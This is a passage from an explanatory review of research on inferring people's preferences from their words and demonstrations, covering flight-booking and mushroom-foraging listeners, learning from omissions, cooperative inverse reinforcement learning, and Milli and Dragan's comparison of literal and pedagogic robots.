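As in the mushroom experiment, people worked from assigned preferences. The weights were random, so some customers had to pretend that they liked high prices or long stops. The listener assumes that all sets of weights are equally likely, which was correct for this game but would be wrong for real travellers, most of whom prefer cheaper flights. Lin and colleagues suggest modelling such tendencies in future work. Until someone does, a high score on FlightPref mainly shows that a listener can follow unusual preferences. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that language models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption is a serious error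 when preferences are random, but it would often be a reasonable starting point with real customers.

Lin and colleagues fixed the nearsightedness weight α at 0.5 for every customer and every message. During training, their program estimated what share of messages were descriptions, but they did not use this estimate to set α. Because α enters the formula linearly, a listener that treated α as unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, would draw the same conclusions from a customer's first message as one that fixed it at 0.5. But after two or three messages that read like lists of preferences, it could infer that this customer tends to describe, and give more weight to the wording of her next message. The gap between the full listener and the switching oracle suggests that this may help.

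The flight listener also received only messages that customers had written to human assistants, at points where those assistants needed them, and had no live interaction with customers. In the game with coloured shapes, the three programs improved more over successive levels with live teachers than on recorded comments, because live teachers could respond to what the program had just done. The flight listener might also benefit from live customers.

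There is also no human score to compare with 59.1 percent. Human assistants chose from only one new set of flights at a time, not from 1,000 sets, so we do not know how much of a customer's reward function a careful person could recover from the same messages.

### What later researchers did with the data

Peng and colleagues sampled 20 of the reward functions, with their original descriptions, and had GPT-4 mark which of the eight features each description treated as relevant. They combined these labels with comparisons between pairs of flights and between individual features. Their method learned an accurate reward function from fewer examples than a method that used only comparisons between flights.

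This method uses language much more simply than the original study did. GPT-4 outputs only 1 or 0 for each feature, so "anything but american" and "american" would produce the same result. The method has to learn from the comparisons whether the person likes the airline. It also ignores the order of the messages and has no model of how a speaker chooses among them. But it assumes that features the speaker leaves out are irrelevant to her choice, much as the pragmatic listener did in the game with coloured shapes.

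Other researchers kept the game and dropped the messages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language models a customer's choices over five rounds of flights and let them ask questions before predicting the next choice. Their method asks a question q only if it is worth more than it costs the customer to answer:

value of q = (expected reward of the best choice after hearing the answer) − (expected reward of the best choice now)

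A question can therefore be useless even when the listener is very uncertain, if every likely answer would lead to the same booking. Across flight booking and three other tasks, this rule matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned them for each condition. The result supports Lin and colleagues' suggestion that a listener could use its uncertainty about the reward to decide when to ask.

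*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) used a related flight task to train language models to update their beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) later examined the resulting models. In the later paper's version, flights have four features and the customer reveals her preferences only through her choices. A model trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant matched that assistant's recommendation 84 percent of the time. A model trained on the customers' true choices matched it 69 percent of the time, and the original model's agreement rate was close to chance. The true choice may be a poor training target early in a game, because even an ideal assistant can't yet tell which flight the customer will prefer.

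The tasks used by Dong and colleagues and by Tsvilodub and colleagues do not involve interpreting customers' original messages. Peng and colleagues measured the probability that their model gave to the best flight rather than held-out accuracy. None of the three studies therefore shows whether a newer listener would do better than 59.1 percent on the original messages.

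## What can a listener conclude from what a speaker leaves out?

A speaker's silence about a feature is evidence that it matters less to her, provided that speakers are more likely to mention a feature the more it matters to them. In the first worked example, a traveller asks for "the JetBlue one" without mentioning price. The listener halves its estimate of how much she cares about cheapness, because a traveller who cared a lot would probably have asked for "the cheap one".

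### What "green is +2" implies about spots

In Sumers and colleagues' mushroom example, a pragmatic listener who hears "green is +2" considers it unlikely that any of the three textures is worth +2 or −2, although the guide has not mentioned texture. A literal listener would still consider all five possible values equally likely for each texture.

A smaller version shows where this comes from. Suppose green is worth +2, spots have an unknown value, and every other feature is worth 0. The guide tells the truth, can describe either green or spots, and cares only about later patches. Describing green earns the tourist 0.85 more per pick than saying nothing. With β and β_L both set to 3, the tourist reasons as follows.

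| Value of spots | Reward gained by describing spots | Chance that she describes green instead | Probability after "green is +2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| +1 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| −2 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

Each value started at a probability of 0.20, so one silence changes the listener's beliefs only a little. He learns more about the value's size than about its sign, and the average stays close to zero, at −0.09.

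The JetBlue listener instead lowered its estimate of the weight itself when the traveller didn't mention a feature, because she names features she likes and would hardly ever mention one she hated. The mushroom guide mentions bad features too. A listener therefore has to know whether the traveller complains as well as praises before it can interpret her silence about Delta.

In the mushroom experiment, the inference that omitted features matter less is right about textures, which matter half as much as green, but wrong about blue, which is as bad as green is good. The guide leaves blue out because avoiding a bad colour earns the tourist less than finding a good one. The pragmatic reading of participants' descriptions lost 0.07 per pick on average, so any gain from interpreting omissions did not make up for the listener's other errors.

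### Learning what words mean from words not used

A few years before the mushroom model, McDowell and Goodman (2019), in *Learning from Omission*, used the words speakers left unsaid to learn word meanings rather than preferences. They made pragmatic reasoning part of training, using data from reference games, whereas earlier researchers had added it to language systems that were already trained.

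Suppose a speaker sees a teal patch next to a blue one and says "teal". Ordinary training uses this example to adjust the meaning of "teal". Training through a pragmatic listener also adjusts the meaning of "blue", because the listener's prediction depends on how well the words the speaker rejected would have worked. McDowell and Goodman found that training this way made interpretation more accurate, especially when data was sparse and the language complex.

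### Asking people which features drove their choice

Peng and colleagues build inference from omission into how they collect preferences. A person sees two mushrooms and says which she prefers. She also says which has the better colour, smell and so on, and describes in words the features that mattered to her decision.

The program fits a reward function to both kinds of comparison by minimising a joint loss:

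loss = (1 − m) × L_option + m × L_feature

L_option is the sum of −ln P(a ≻ b) over all pairs in which she preferred a to b, where

P(a ≻ b) = exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)))

L_feature has the same form, but uses one feature's contribution to the reward instead of the total reward. This works only if the total is a sum of separate contributions. The mixing weight m, which Peng and colleagues call β, worked best at 0.5.

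The method then treats every feature she did not name as irrelevant to that choice. Suppose she preferred a short green mushroom to a tall red one and mentioned only colour. The method swaps the heights to add a second comparison, in which she prefers a tall green mushroom to a short red one. If k unnamed features differ between the mushrooms, swapping them in every combination gives 2ᵏ − 1 extra comparisons. One answer about mushrooms with six features can therefore yield 31 extra comparisons if she names only one feature, and none if she names all six.

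The swaps pull the weights of unnamed features towards zero. In the example, let colour add 2 to the green mushroom's advantage and let height add y. The original and swapped pairs together have a loss of

ln(1 + exp(−(2 + y))) + ln(1 + exp(−(2 − y)))

This is 0.25 when y is 0 and 0.36 when y is 1 or −1. Without a speaker model, the sum is always lowest when y is 0, however likely this person would have been to mention height.

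Peng and colleagues simulated a person who answered every question perfectly, using reward functions in which one, three or all six features mattered. They tested four kinds of query: plain comparisons, comparisons with feature preferences, comparisons with swaps, and all of these together. Using all of them together required the fewest comparisons to learn an accurate reward function, and plain comparisons did worst. The improvement was largest when few features mattered, which is also when swaps add the most data.

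Peng and colleagues show the reduction in comparisons as learning curves and do not state how many each method needed. Counting comparisons also favours the richer queries, because someone who compares two mushrooms overall and then on each of six features makes seven judgements that count as one comparison.

In the flight task, Peng and colleagues turned each set of three flights into two pairwise comparisons, and the full method again beat plain comparisons. This was a harder test of learning from silence, because each feature's weight had only a one-in-five chance of being zero, so an average of 6.4 of the eight features mattered. A customer who asked only for a long stop and few stops had probably left out several features that affected her reward. However, the reported result doesn't show how much the program learned from silence and how much it learned from the feature comparisons.

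Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, 12 for each of three query types. Each person answered 30 queries, five for each of six reward functions, and the full method again learned best. People who judged every feature found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02), were more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03) than people who gave only comparisons. People who gave comparisons and also described the important features did not differ significantly from the comparison-only group on any of these measures (p = 0.43, 0.19 and 0.41). But with 12 people per group, such a test reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the descriptions may still have taken some extra effort.

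Later work on robots makes a similar assumption about what people leave out. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model to score behaviour on features that match a person's stated reason, such as "avoids collisions", and to give less weight to unrelated context. Its reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the baselines when test conditions differed from training. This training helps when an unmentioned feature only happened to accompany the preferred behaviour, but it would also play down an unmentioned feature that mattered. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model selects the parts of a robot's situation that matter for an instruction, and the reward model learns to ignore the rest. The language model could include something the person never mentioned if it infers that the instruction depends on it.

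### When silence has another cause

A speaker may leave out a feature for reasons that have little to do with how much she cares about it.

A speaker may leave out a preference because she takes it for granted. A traveller flying to a wedding doesn't say that she wants to arrive before the ceremony, because any agent would assume so. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) describes a similar habit in image captions, where people write "a cat and a dog" even when "a cat left of a dog" would be true, because the position seems unimportant. The mushroom model has no preferences that can be taken for granted, since the tourist starts by expecting every feature to be worth zero. A booking agent should start from what most travellers want and not lower those weights just because nobody mentioned them. If it is unsure, it can offer a cheap JetBlue flight that lands an hour after the ceremony and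 see whether she refuses.

A speaker may leave out a feature because it is the same for every option. If all three flights cost $200, even a traveller who cares a lot about price has no reason to mention it. The agent can check this without asking her. A speaker model with a horizon of 1 already allows for it, because mentioning a shared feature would not change the current booking. With a longer horizon, her silence about price is more informative, since price could matter on later trips.

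Peng and colleagues' method also handles this case, because swapping two equal prices leaves the comparison unchanged. They chose this more cautious method over a bolder version that would replace unnamed features with any possible value. Because she didn't mention price, a listener using the bolder version would conclude that she would pay $900 as readily as $200.

A speaker may leave out a feature because she finds it awkward to mention. A traveller with a medical condition may need an aisle seat near the toilet but say only that she wants few stops. The agent can offer two seats that differ only in position and see which one she takes, or give her an easier way to tell it. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people select any number of predefined reasons for each preference. Not selecting a reason is better evidence that it doesn't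 matter to the speaker than not mentioning it, because every reason on the list is equally easy to select. But the list may not include her reason, or she may not want to select it.

What people admit to ignoring can also depend on the survey. *Mode and Frame Matter* compared combinations of survey method and sample in a choice experiment. About 11 percent of respondents from an internet panel reported ignoring cost, compared with 24 percent in another group. The groups differed in both recruitment and survey method, so awkwardness about admitting to ignoring cost may explain only part of the difference, or none.

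### Features the speaker never considered

An omission is hardest to interpret when the feature has not occurred to the speaker. For example, a traveller comparing connections through London may not have thought about whether she would have to change airports there.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found that people often overlook objectives that matter to them. In three studies, people listed their objectives for decisions they cared about, and later identified further objectives as personally relevant. They had left out nearly half of the objectives they eventually identified, and rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. People may agree too readily that a suggested objective matters to them, but the result is still a serious problem for a listener who infers preferences from what a speaker leaves out.

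Suppose a listener thinks a feature is equally likely to matter or not, and the speaker never mentions features that don't matter. If she mentions 90 percent of those that do, her silence about a feature lowers the probability that it matters from 0.50 to 0.09. If she mentions only half of them, the probability falls only to 0.33. And if the features she forgets are almost as important as the ones she names, the listener learns little from her silence about how much a feature matters.

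Lin and colleagues found, by contrast, that flight customers tended to mention their strongest preferences first. But those customers could see their weights, as could the mushroom guides and the participants in Peng and colleagues' user study. Almost all the evidence that people mention what matters most therefore comes from tasks in which they were unlikely to overlook a feature.

Observing choices doesn't solve this problem, because a feature she has overlooked doesn't affect what she picks either. Economists use the term attribute non-attendance for weighing only some of the features of the options. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* tries to separate it from real differences in taste. In *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, a statistical model estimated that only 9 percent of respondents considered all four features of the vaccines,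 and that 27 percent ignored adverse reactions. It seems unlikely that so many people were indifferent to side effects.

An agent could instead observe what the person looks at. *Lost in the crowd?* used eye-tracking to record which features people attended to when choosing between conventional and complementary medicine. A booking site could record whether the traveller opened the details of the connection. If she opened them and still didn't mention the change of airports, she is less likely to mind it. If she never opened them, her silence is very weak evidence of that.

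The agent could also remind her and see whether her choice changes. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* tested this in a study of livestock markets. In one model, the estimated share of people who ignored only the market fee fell from 77 to 49 percent after the reminder, but the share who ignored only the veterinary clinic rose from 2 to 11 percent, and the share who ignored only the feed shop rose by about as much. The reminder seems to have redirected people's attention more than it widened it, although in a second model the estimated share who considered everything rose from 6 to 18 percent.

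Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tested ways to help people name more of what they want. They identified two reasons people omit objectives, which are that they don't consider a broad enough range and don't think deeply enough within the range they do consider. Naming categories of objectives for people helped them produce more objectives without lowering the quality. So did telling them that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do better. Sample objectives helped less. An agent might therefore do better to ask "Does anything about the connection matter to you?" than to offer a few examples.

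The agent can separate the remaining explanations by offering two flights that differ only in whether she must change airports. If she has a clear preference straight away, the airport change mattered to her all along, and her reason for not mentioning it, whether she took it for granted or found it awkward to bring up, makes little difference to the booking. If she has no preference until the agent explains the change, she probably had not considered it. However, the explanation might also have created the preference, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot rule that out.

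## Is it safer to take people literally?

A pragmatic listener can learn from a traveller's silence about price because it assumes she chose her words with a listener in mind. If she didn't, the listener may draw the wrong conclusion. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that a learner should worry more about this mistake than about the opposite one, overlooking that someone is teaching it. They had in mind robots that learn from watching people, but their theorem applies whenever a person and a machine share the same payoff, including in conversation.

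### The case for expecting people to teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, but only as a means to that reward.

In one of their examples, the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, they are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth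 50. She loses 0.04 on the items she makes herself but gains 3.2 on the ones the robot makes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy for a person and a robot does not, in general, have the person act as if the robot weren't there. They conclude that designers should expect people to act less efficiently in order to teach the robot.

The robot may then do better by interpreting her behaviour as teaching. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, simulated a human and a robot cooking together. The robot doesn't know which recipe she has in mind. With two recipes, it starts out believing that she wants salad. She waits when she could have added spinach, and a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach to show it. With four recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5),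 a teaching human and a pragmatic robot cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time. When the human ignored what the robot might infer, and the robot assumed she was ignoring it, they succeeded 46 percent of the time. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends the comparison to different numbers of recipes and reports that teaching emerges from solving the game.

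These simulations change the human and the robot together. The robot's model of the human is correct in both conditions, so the results don't show what happens when that model is wrong.

### Two kinds of human and two kinds of robot

Milli and Dragan define four characters, each in terms of the one before. For a demonstration d and a reward function r, with all reward functions equally likely at first:

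Literal human: H₀(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d))

Literal robot: R₀(r | d) ∝ H₀(d | r)

Pedagogic human: H₁(d | r) ∝ R₀(r | d)

Pedagogic robot: R₁(r | d) ∝ H₁(d | r)

The literal human just tries to do well at the task, with some noise. The literal robot applies Bayes' rule assuming she behaves this way. The pedagogic human favours demonstrations that would lead the literal robot to the right answer. The pedagogic robot, which corresponds to the pragmatic listener, applies Bayes' rule assuming she is teaching.

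In Milli and Dragan's main example, a robot knows it may use the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person take one walk. If the grass is forbidden, she keeps to the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to walk on either, whereas a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

| Type of human the robot assumes | Chance of pavement if grass is allowed | Chance of pavement if grass is forbidden | Robot's probability that grass is allowed, after seeing pavement |
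|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pedagogic | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the robot starts at 0.5. If a literal human happens to take the pavement, a pedagogic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, even if she would have been happy on either. A pedagogic human who takes the pavement is signalling as clearly as she can that the grass is forbidden, but a literal robot still thinks there is a one-third chance that it is allowed.

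### The ranking and its proof

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that human H and robot R share. It could be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's guess. Milli and Dragan assume that each robot is a best response to the human it expects, meaning that no other robot would do better with her. They assume less about the human. With the literal robot, H₁ only has to do at least as well as H₀. It follows that

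U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.

U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀.

U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

A robot that takes a teacher literally therefore does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. The proof doesn't depend on the details of the task, and it also works for more sophisticated humans and robots, as long as they are one level of reasoning apart in the same way.

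### What the ranking leaves open

The two mismatches differ in the human as well as the robot. A literal robot paired with a pedagogic human benefits from the human's teaching, while a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human does not. A designer can choose only the robot, so she needs to know how each robot would do with the people it will actually work with.

If a share p of them are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot earns more on average when

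p × [U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)] > (1 − p) × [U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)]

The left side is what the pedagogic robot gains with people who teach, and the right side is what it loses with people who don't. The theorem shows that neither bracket is negative, but not which is larger.

Suppose the robot will later have one chance to take a shortcut across the grass. The reward for crossing is −1 if the grass is forbidden and 1, 3 or 10 if it is allowed. The grass is allowed half the time, and the robot crosses whenever it expects a positive reward on average, given its beliefs.

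| Human and robot | Shortcut worth 1 | Shortcut worth 3 | Shortcut worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pedagogic robot | 0.50 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| Literal human, pedagogic robot | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| Pedagogic robot is better when p exceeds | (always a tie) | 0.33 | 0.80 |

When the shortcut is worth 3, the literal robot crosses even after seeing the person take the pavement, because a one-in-three chance of gaining 3 outweighs a two-in-three chance of losing 1. The pedagogic robot stays off the grass. It does 0.50 better than the literal robot with people who teach and 0.25 worse with people who don't, so it is better if more than a third of people teach. When the shortcut is worth 10, wrongly staying off the grass loses much more, and the pedagogic robot is better only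 if more than four fifths of people teach.

When the shortcut is worth 1, the literal and pedagogic robots always act the same way. Yet the literal robot earns 0.50 with a pedagogic human, while the pedagogic robot earns 0.25 with a literal human. The difference comes entirely from the human, so it is not a reason for the designer to prefer either robot.

The ranking clearly favors the literal robot for a designer who cares only about the worse of the two cases. Both robots do at least as well with the pedagogic human as with the literal one, so the literal human is the worse case, and there the literal robot does at least as well as the other robot. But if most people teach, the literal robot can perform much worse than the other.

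The theorem also assumes that the pedagogic human is teaching a literal robot, but people may expect it to interpret them pragmatically. Fisac and colleagues point out that a human and a pragmatic robot could settle on an odd convention where she presses a blue button to ask for a red object and a red button to ask for a blue one. A literal robot would then fetch the wrong object every time. She would do better if she weren't trying to communicate, so the middle inequality fails. A traveller who leaves out price because she expects the agent to notice the omission has a milder version of this problem if the agent is literal.

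### People in a grid of coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from *Showing versus Doing* (2016). For that study, Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded two because of missing data. Participants moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. They could cross orange, purple and cyan tiles on the way, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step. This gives eight possible reward functions, and each person played one round with each.

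Half of the participants only had to reach the goal. The others also learned that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that the watcher's points would count towards their own bonus. This second group took detours through several safe colours and went back and forth over them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group, and won about as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that nobody is teaching, recovered the rewards better from their moves than from the first group's. This supports the middle inequality for real people, since teaching helped even a literal learner.

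The robots in Milli and Dragan's test used models from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). The modelled teacher earns her points in the grid plus a bonus each time a move makes a literal observer more confident of the true reward function. Each robot observed a demonstration and chose the reward function that was most probable under its model. Its score was the share of correct answers, and random guessing would be right one time in eight.

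With real demonstrations, the pairs came out in this order, best first:

1. literal robot, people who were teaching
2. pedagogic robot, people who were teaching
3. literal robot, people who were not teaching
4. pedagogic robot, people who were not teaching

The literal robot did significantly better with teachers than the pedagogic robot did with non-teachers, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot also did better when both watched teachers, which the theorem rules out if the pedagogic robot's model of teachers is right. In simulations where the teachers followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, so the real teachers must have deviated from the model.

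If the observed ranking is accurate, the pedagogic robot does no better with people who teach and does worse with people who don't, so no value of p would favour it. However, its deficit with teachers was not statistically significant, and about 30 people produced those demonstrations, so a small advantage for the pedagogic robot is still possible.

The results were different for human observers. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed the same 464 demonstrations to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. They told some observers that the demonstrator knew someone was watching and was trying to show which colours were safe. This information raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.14. An observer who was right 80 percent of the time without it would be right about 82 percent of the time with it. There was no sign that it helped less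 when the demonstrator had not been teaching, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small disadvantage. People may look more carefully when they think someone is showing them something. They may also use a better model of teachers than the robot had.

### Why did the pedagogic robot do badly?

Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people asked to teach do so only some of the time. The literal model fit better for 89.7 percent of the people who weren't asked to teach, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0 percent of those who were.

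Milli and Dragan simulated two ways a population might mix pedagogic and literal teaching. In the first, 70 percent of the simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. In the second, each teacher followed the pedagogic model at each step with probability α and the literal model otherwise. An α of 0.5 best fitted the real teachers as a group, and with that value the pedagogic robot was right 97 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 90 percent again when each simulated teacher was given the α estimated for a real one. These individual values varied widely and tended to form two clusters.

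Even at 90 percent, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too. Milli and Dragan conclude that the best argument for the literal robot is its robustness to departures that nobody has identified.

One of their results suggests what such departures might look like. A mixture with α at only 0.01 or 0.99 fitted the teachers far better than either pure model. Such a small admixture can make a big difference if people sometimes do things that a pure model treats as almost impossible, because the mixture gives those actions at least 1 percent of the probability that the other model gives them. Similarly, if a person makes one move that a robot's model treats as nearly impossible under her true reward function, a robot that multiplies probabilities step by step may rule out that reward function for good.

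### A model that predicts better can infer worse

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pedagogic robot the mixture model, which describes teachers much better, but this did not improve its performance. They explain that predicting what people do is a different task from inferring what they want, and illustrate this with a small numerical example that can be restated in terms of flights.

Suppose travellers who care about the airline make three remarks, saying "the JetBlue one" twice and "the early one" once. Travellers who care about price make six, saying "the early one" twice and "the cheap one" four times. Model A gives price-minded travellers a one-third chance of saying "the early one" and a two-thirds chance of saying "the cheap one", as in the data. Model B swaps these two probabilities. Both models match the data for travellers who care about the airline.

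| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the nine remarks, given who made them | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |
| Chance that "the early one" came from a price-minded traveller | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Probability of the nine correct types, given the remarks | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model A predicts the remarks four times as well, but model B is better at working out who made them. (Milli and Dragan print an exponent of 3 where their data imply 2, which would make the last figure 0.099 and reverse the result. With the correct exponent, their claim holds.)

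Model B wins only because the listener starts by wrongly assuming that the two kinds of traveller are equally common, when two thirds of the remarks come from price-minded ones. Model B overestimates how often these travellers say "the early one", which happens to cancel the listener's error. If the listener started with the right proportions, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128.

In the gridworld, all eight reward functions were equally common and the robots assumed they were, so this error can't explain the result there. A model can also improve its predictions in ways unrelated to rewards, such as capturing which way round people like to walk. If its predictions of how they respond to safe and dangerous colours are still wrong, the robot's guesses about their rewards may not improve.

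### Can the listener tell whom it is dealing with?

Sumers and colleagues cite Milli and Dragan's warning and respond with a listener that infers the mushroom guide's horizon together with her reward weights, instead of assuming a horizon in advance. This listener earned more reward than the literal listener when given real people's utterances.

Some of the disagreement is about what "literal" means. Milli and Dragan's literal robot treats every move as evidence about rewards, whereas the literal mushroom tourist learns nothing about spots or colours from an instruction. His beliefs would be correct only if the guide named mushrooms or picked true descriptions at random. People often walk across a lawn with no audience in mind, but they rarely give advice that way. The threshold's p is therefore close to 1 for advice, but it is still unclear how far ahead the speaker is thinking.

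Inferring the horizon also accounts for little of the lead over the literal tourist. The listener that assumed a horizon of 4 for everyone, too long for most of the utterances, kept most of that lead. So in this experiment, overestimating how far ahead people were thinking worked better than taking them literally.

The results for descriptions, however, fit Milli and Dragan's warning. As in the gridworld, taking people literally worked better even though they really were communicating, probably in part because the model of how they communicated was wrong.

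It is unclear why allowing for different kinds of people helped with mushrooms but not in the gridworld. No experiment has compared the two settings directly, but they differ in ways that probably matter.

One difference is that the mushroom listener infers something about the individual guide. Milli and Dragan introduce their repair as a robot that estimates how pedagogic each person is, but the robot they then describe assumes a mixture at every step, with the same α throughout. It allows for both kinds of behaviour, but it can't accumulate evidence that a particular person is a teacher.

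The listener can also see at once whether a guide gives an instruction or a description, and can infer a good deal about her horizon from that. But in the gridworld, the robot has to infer both the rewards and the person's aim from the same few steps, and a path may reveal little about the aim. In the grass example, if the robot initially thinks that the person is equally likely to be literal or pedagogic, seeing her on the pavement lowers the probability that she is teaching only from 0.50 to 0.40, and seeing her on the grass raises it to 0.67.

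Ho and colleagues used the gridworld demonstrations to test a model observer that inferred both the rewards and whether the person was teaching. It assigned the teachers a higher probability of teaching, but the estimated difference was only 0.09, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

The scoring also matters. The gridworld robots got credit only if their top guess was exactly right. In the earlier example with a spotted red mushroom, not knowing the horizon made the listener less confident in its top-ranked set of weights but didn't change which set ranked first. That extra caution would have made no difference under the gridworld's scoring. It can help when the score is the reward earned in later patches, because the listener then acts on an average over every set of weights it still considers possible.

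A designer can also try to improve how people teach. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, which may favour simple ones, since people can teach better when they can predict what the learner will conclude. A study by Ho and colleagues gives this some support. Observers had 1.5 times the odds of judging correctly when they watched someone who was trying to teach, a much larger effect than that of knowing she was trying. A booking agent could therefore tell the traveller, before she types anything, that it will also use her words to book later trips.

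## Which other wrong assumptions about the speaker mislead the listener?

A traveller who knows that the agent will learn from her words can still speak in ways its model doesn't predict. She may have fewer phrases to choose from than the agent assumes, choose among them carelessly, or mean something different by them. She may also want to hide her preferences.

### Phrases she could not have used

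In the running example, the agent hears "the JetBlue one" and compares it with "the cheap one". Suppose the traveller's screen shows airlines but no prices. She would have said "the JetBlue one" whatever her weights were, so the agent should leave the probability of each of the three weightings at 1/3. An agent that wrongly assumes she saw the prices raises the probability of (2, 0) to 0.59 and lowers that of (0, 2) to 0.08.

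This matters when it changes a booking. Suppose the next choice is between an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap flight on another airline, and the agent knows that the cheap flight's arrival time is worth an extra 0.5 to her. An agent with correct beliefs values the JetBlue flight at 1 on average and the other at 1.5. The misinformed agent values them at 1.51 and 0.99, so it books the JetBlue flight and loses 0.5 on average.

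Freedman and colleagues, who gave the example of the shopper and the peanuts, simulated errors of this kind. Their simulated people demonstrated routes across a grid containing lava, so applying the results to language is an inference. Each person picked the best route from the set she could show, and a robot inferred her reward weights from that route and the set it assumed she had. The researchers compared the robot's inferred weights and reward with those it would have obtained if it had known her real set.

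| Class | Is the best option in the person's real set? | The robot's assumed set | Typical effect on confidence | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | omits some of her options | too confident | 0.04 |
| A2 | yes | adds options she lacked | not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | yes | omits some and adds others | too confident | −0.001 |
| B2 | no | adds options she lacked | not confident enough | 0.23 |
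| B3 | no | omits some and adds others | no clear tendency | 2.06 |

A negative loss means that the wrong set led to better behaviour than the right one. The first two rows mirror each other because of a theorem in the same paper. If the person would pick the same option from either of two sets, the robot's loss from assuming the first set when she has the second equals its gain from assuming the second when she has the first. The expected loss is zero when both cases are equally likely. This doesn't help a designer whose listener always makes the same mistake, for example because it compares every message with the same stock list.

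The tendencies in the confidence column have exceptions. If a person never made mistakes, each additional option she rejected could only rule out more reward functions, so a robot that assumed too large a set of options would be too confident. The price-blind traveller is another exception. She had only one phrase available, so the agent should learn nothing from her using it, and any conclusion it draws from comparing that phrase with others is overconfident.

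By far the worst results came when the person lacked the best option and the robot both assumed she had options she lacked and missed options she had. In one example, she could show only two bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot thought she could also have shown other routes, all shorter and with less lava, so it inferred that she liked lava and long walks. A few such cases account for the average loss of 2.06, since the median loss was 0 and the largest was 24.7.

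The robot can infer the opposite of the truth in this way only if the person chose the worst option in the set the robot assumes she had. If that set includes everything she could have done, this can happen only if she had a single option. The price-blind traveller, for example, has only one phrase available. If she cares only about price, that phrase is the worse of the two the agent assumes she could use, and the probability of her true weights falls from 0.33 to 0.08.

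Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards a large assumed set, which makes the most harmful class less likely. But this can also cause losses. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot's wrong assumption that she had also considered a route avoiding the lava led to a loss of 0.67. For a booking agent, recording what was on the traveller's screen seems more useful than adding more phrases to the list.

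### Overestimating how carefully she speaks

Raising the rationality parameter β from 1 to 3 in the JetBlue example changes the posteriors from 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33 to about 0.67, 0.00 and 0.33. The higher β makes mistakes much harder to undo, although its effect looks small after one message. Suppose the traveller cares only about price, her real β is 1, and she happens to say "the JetBlue one" on the first of several similar occasions. The table shows the probability the agent assigns to her true weights, (0, 2).

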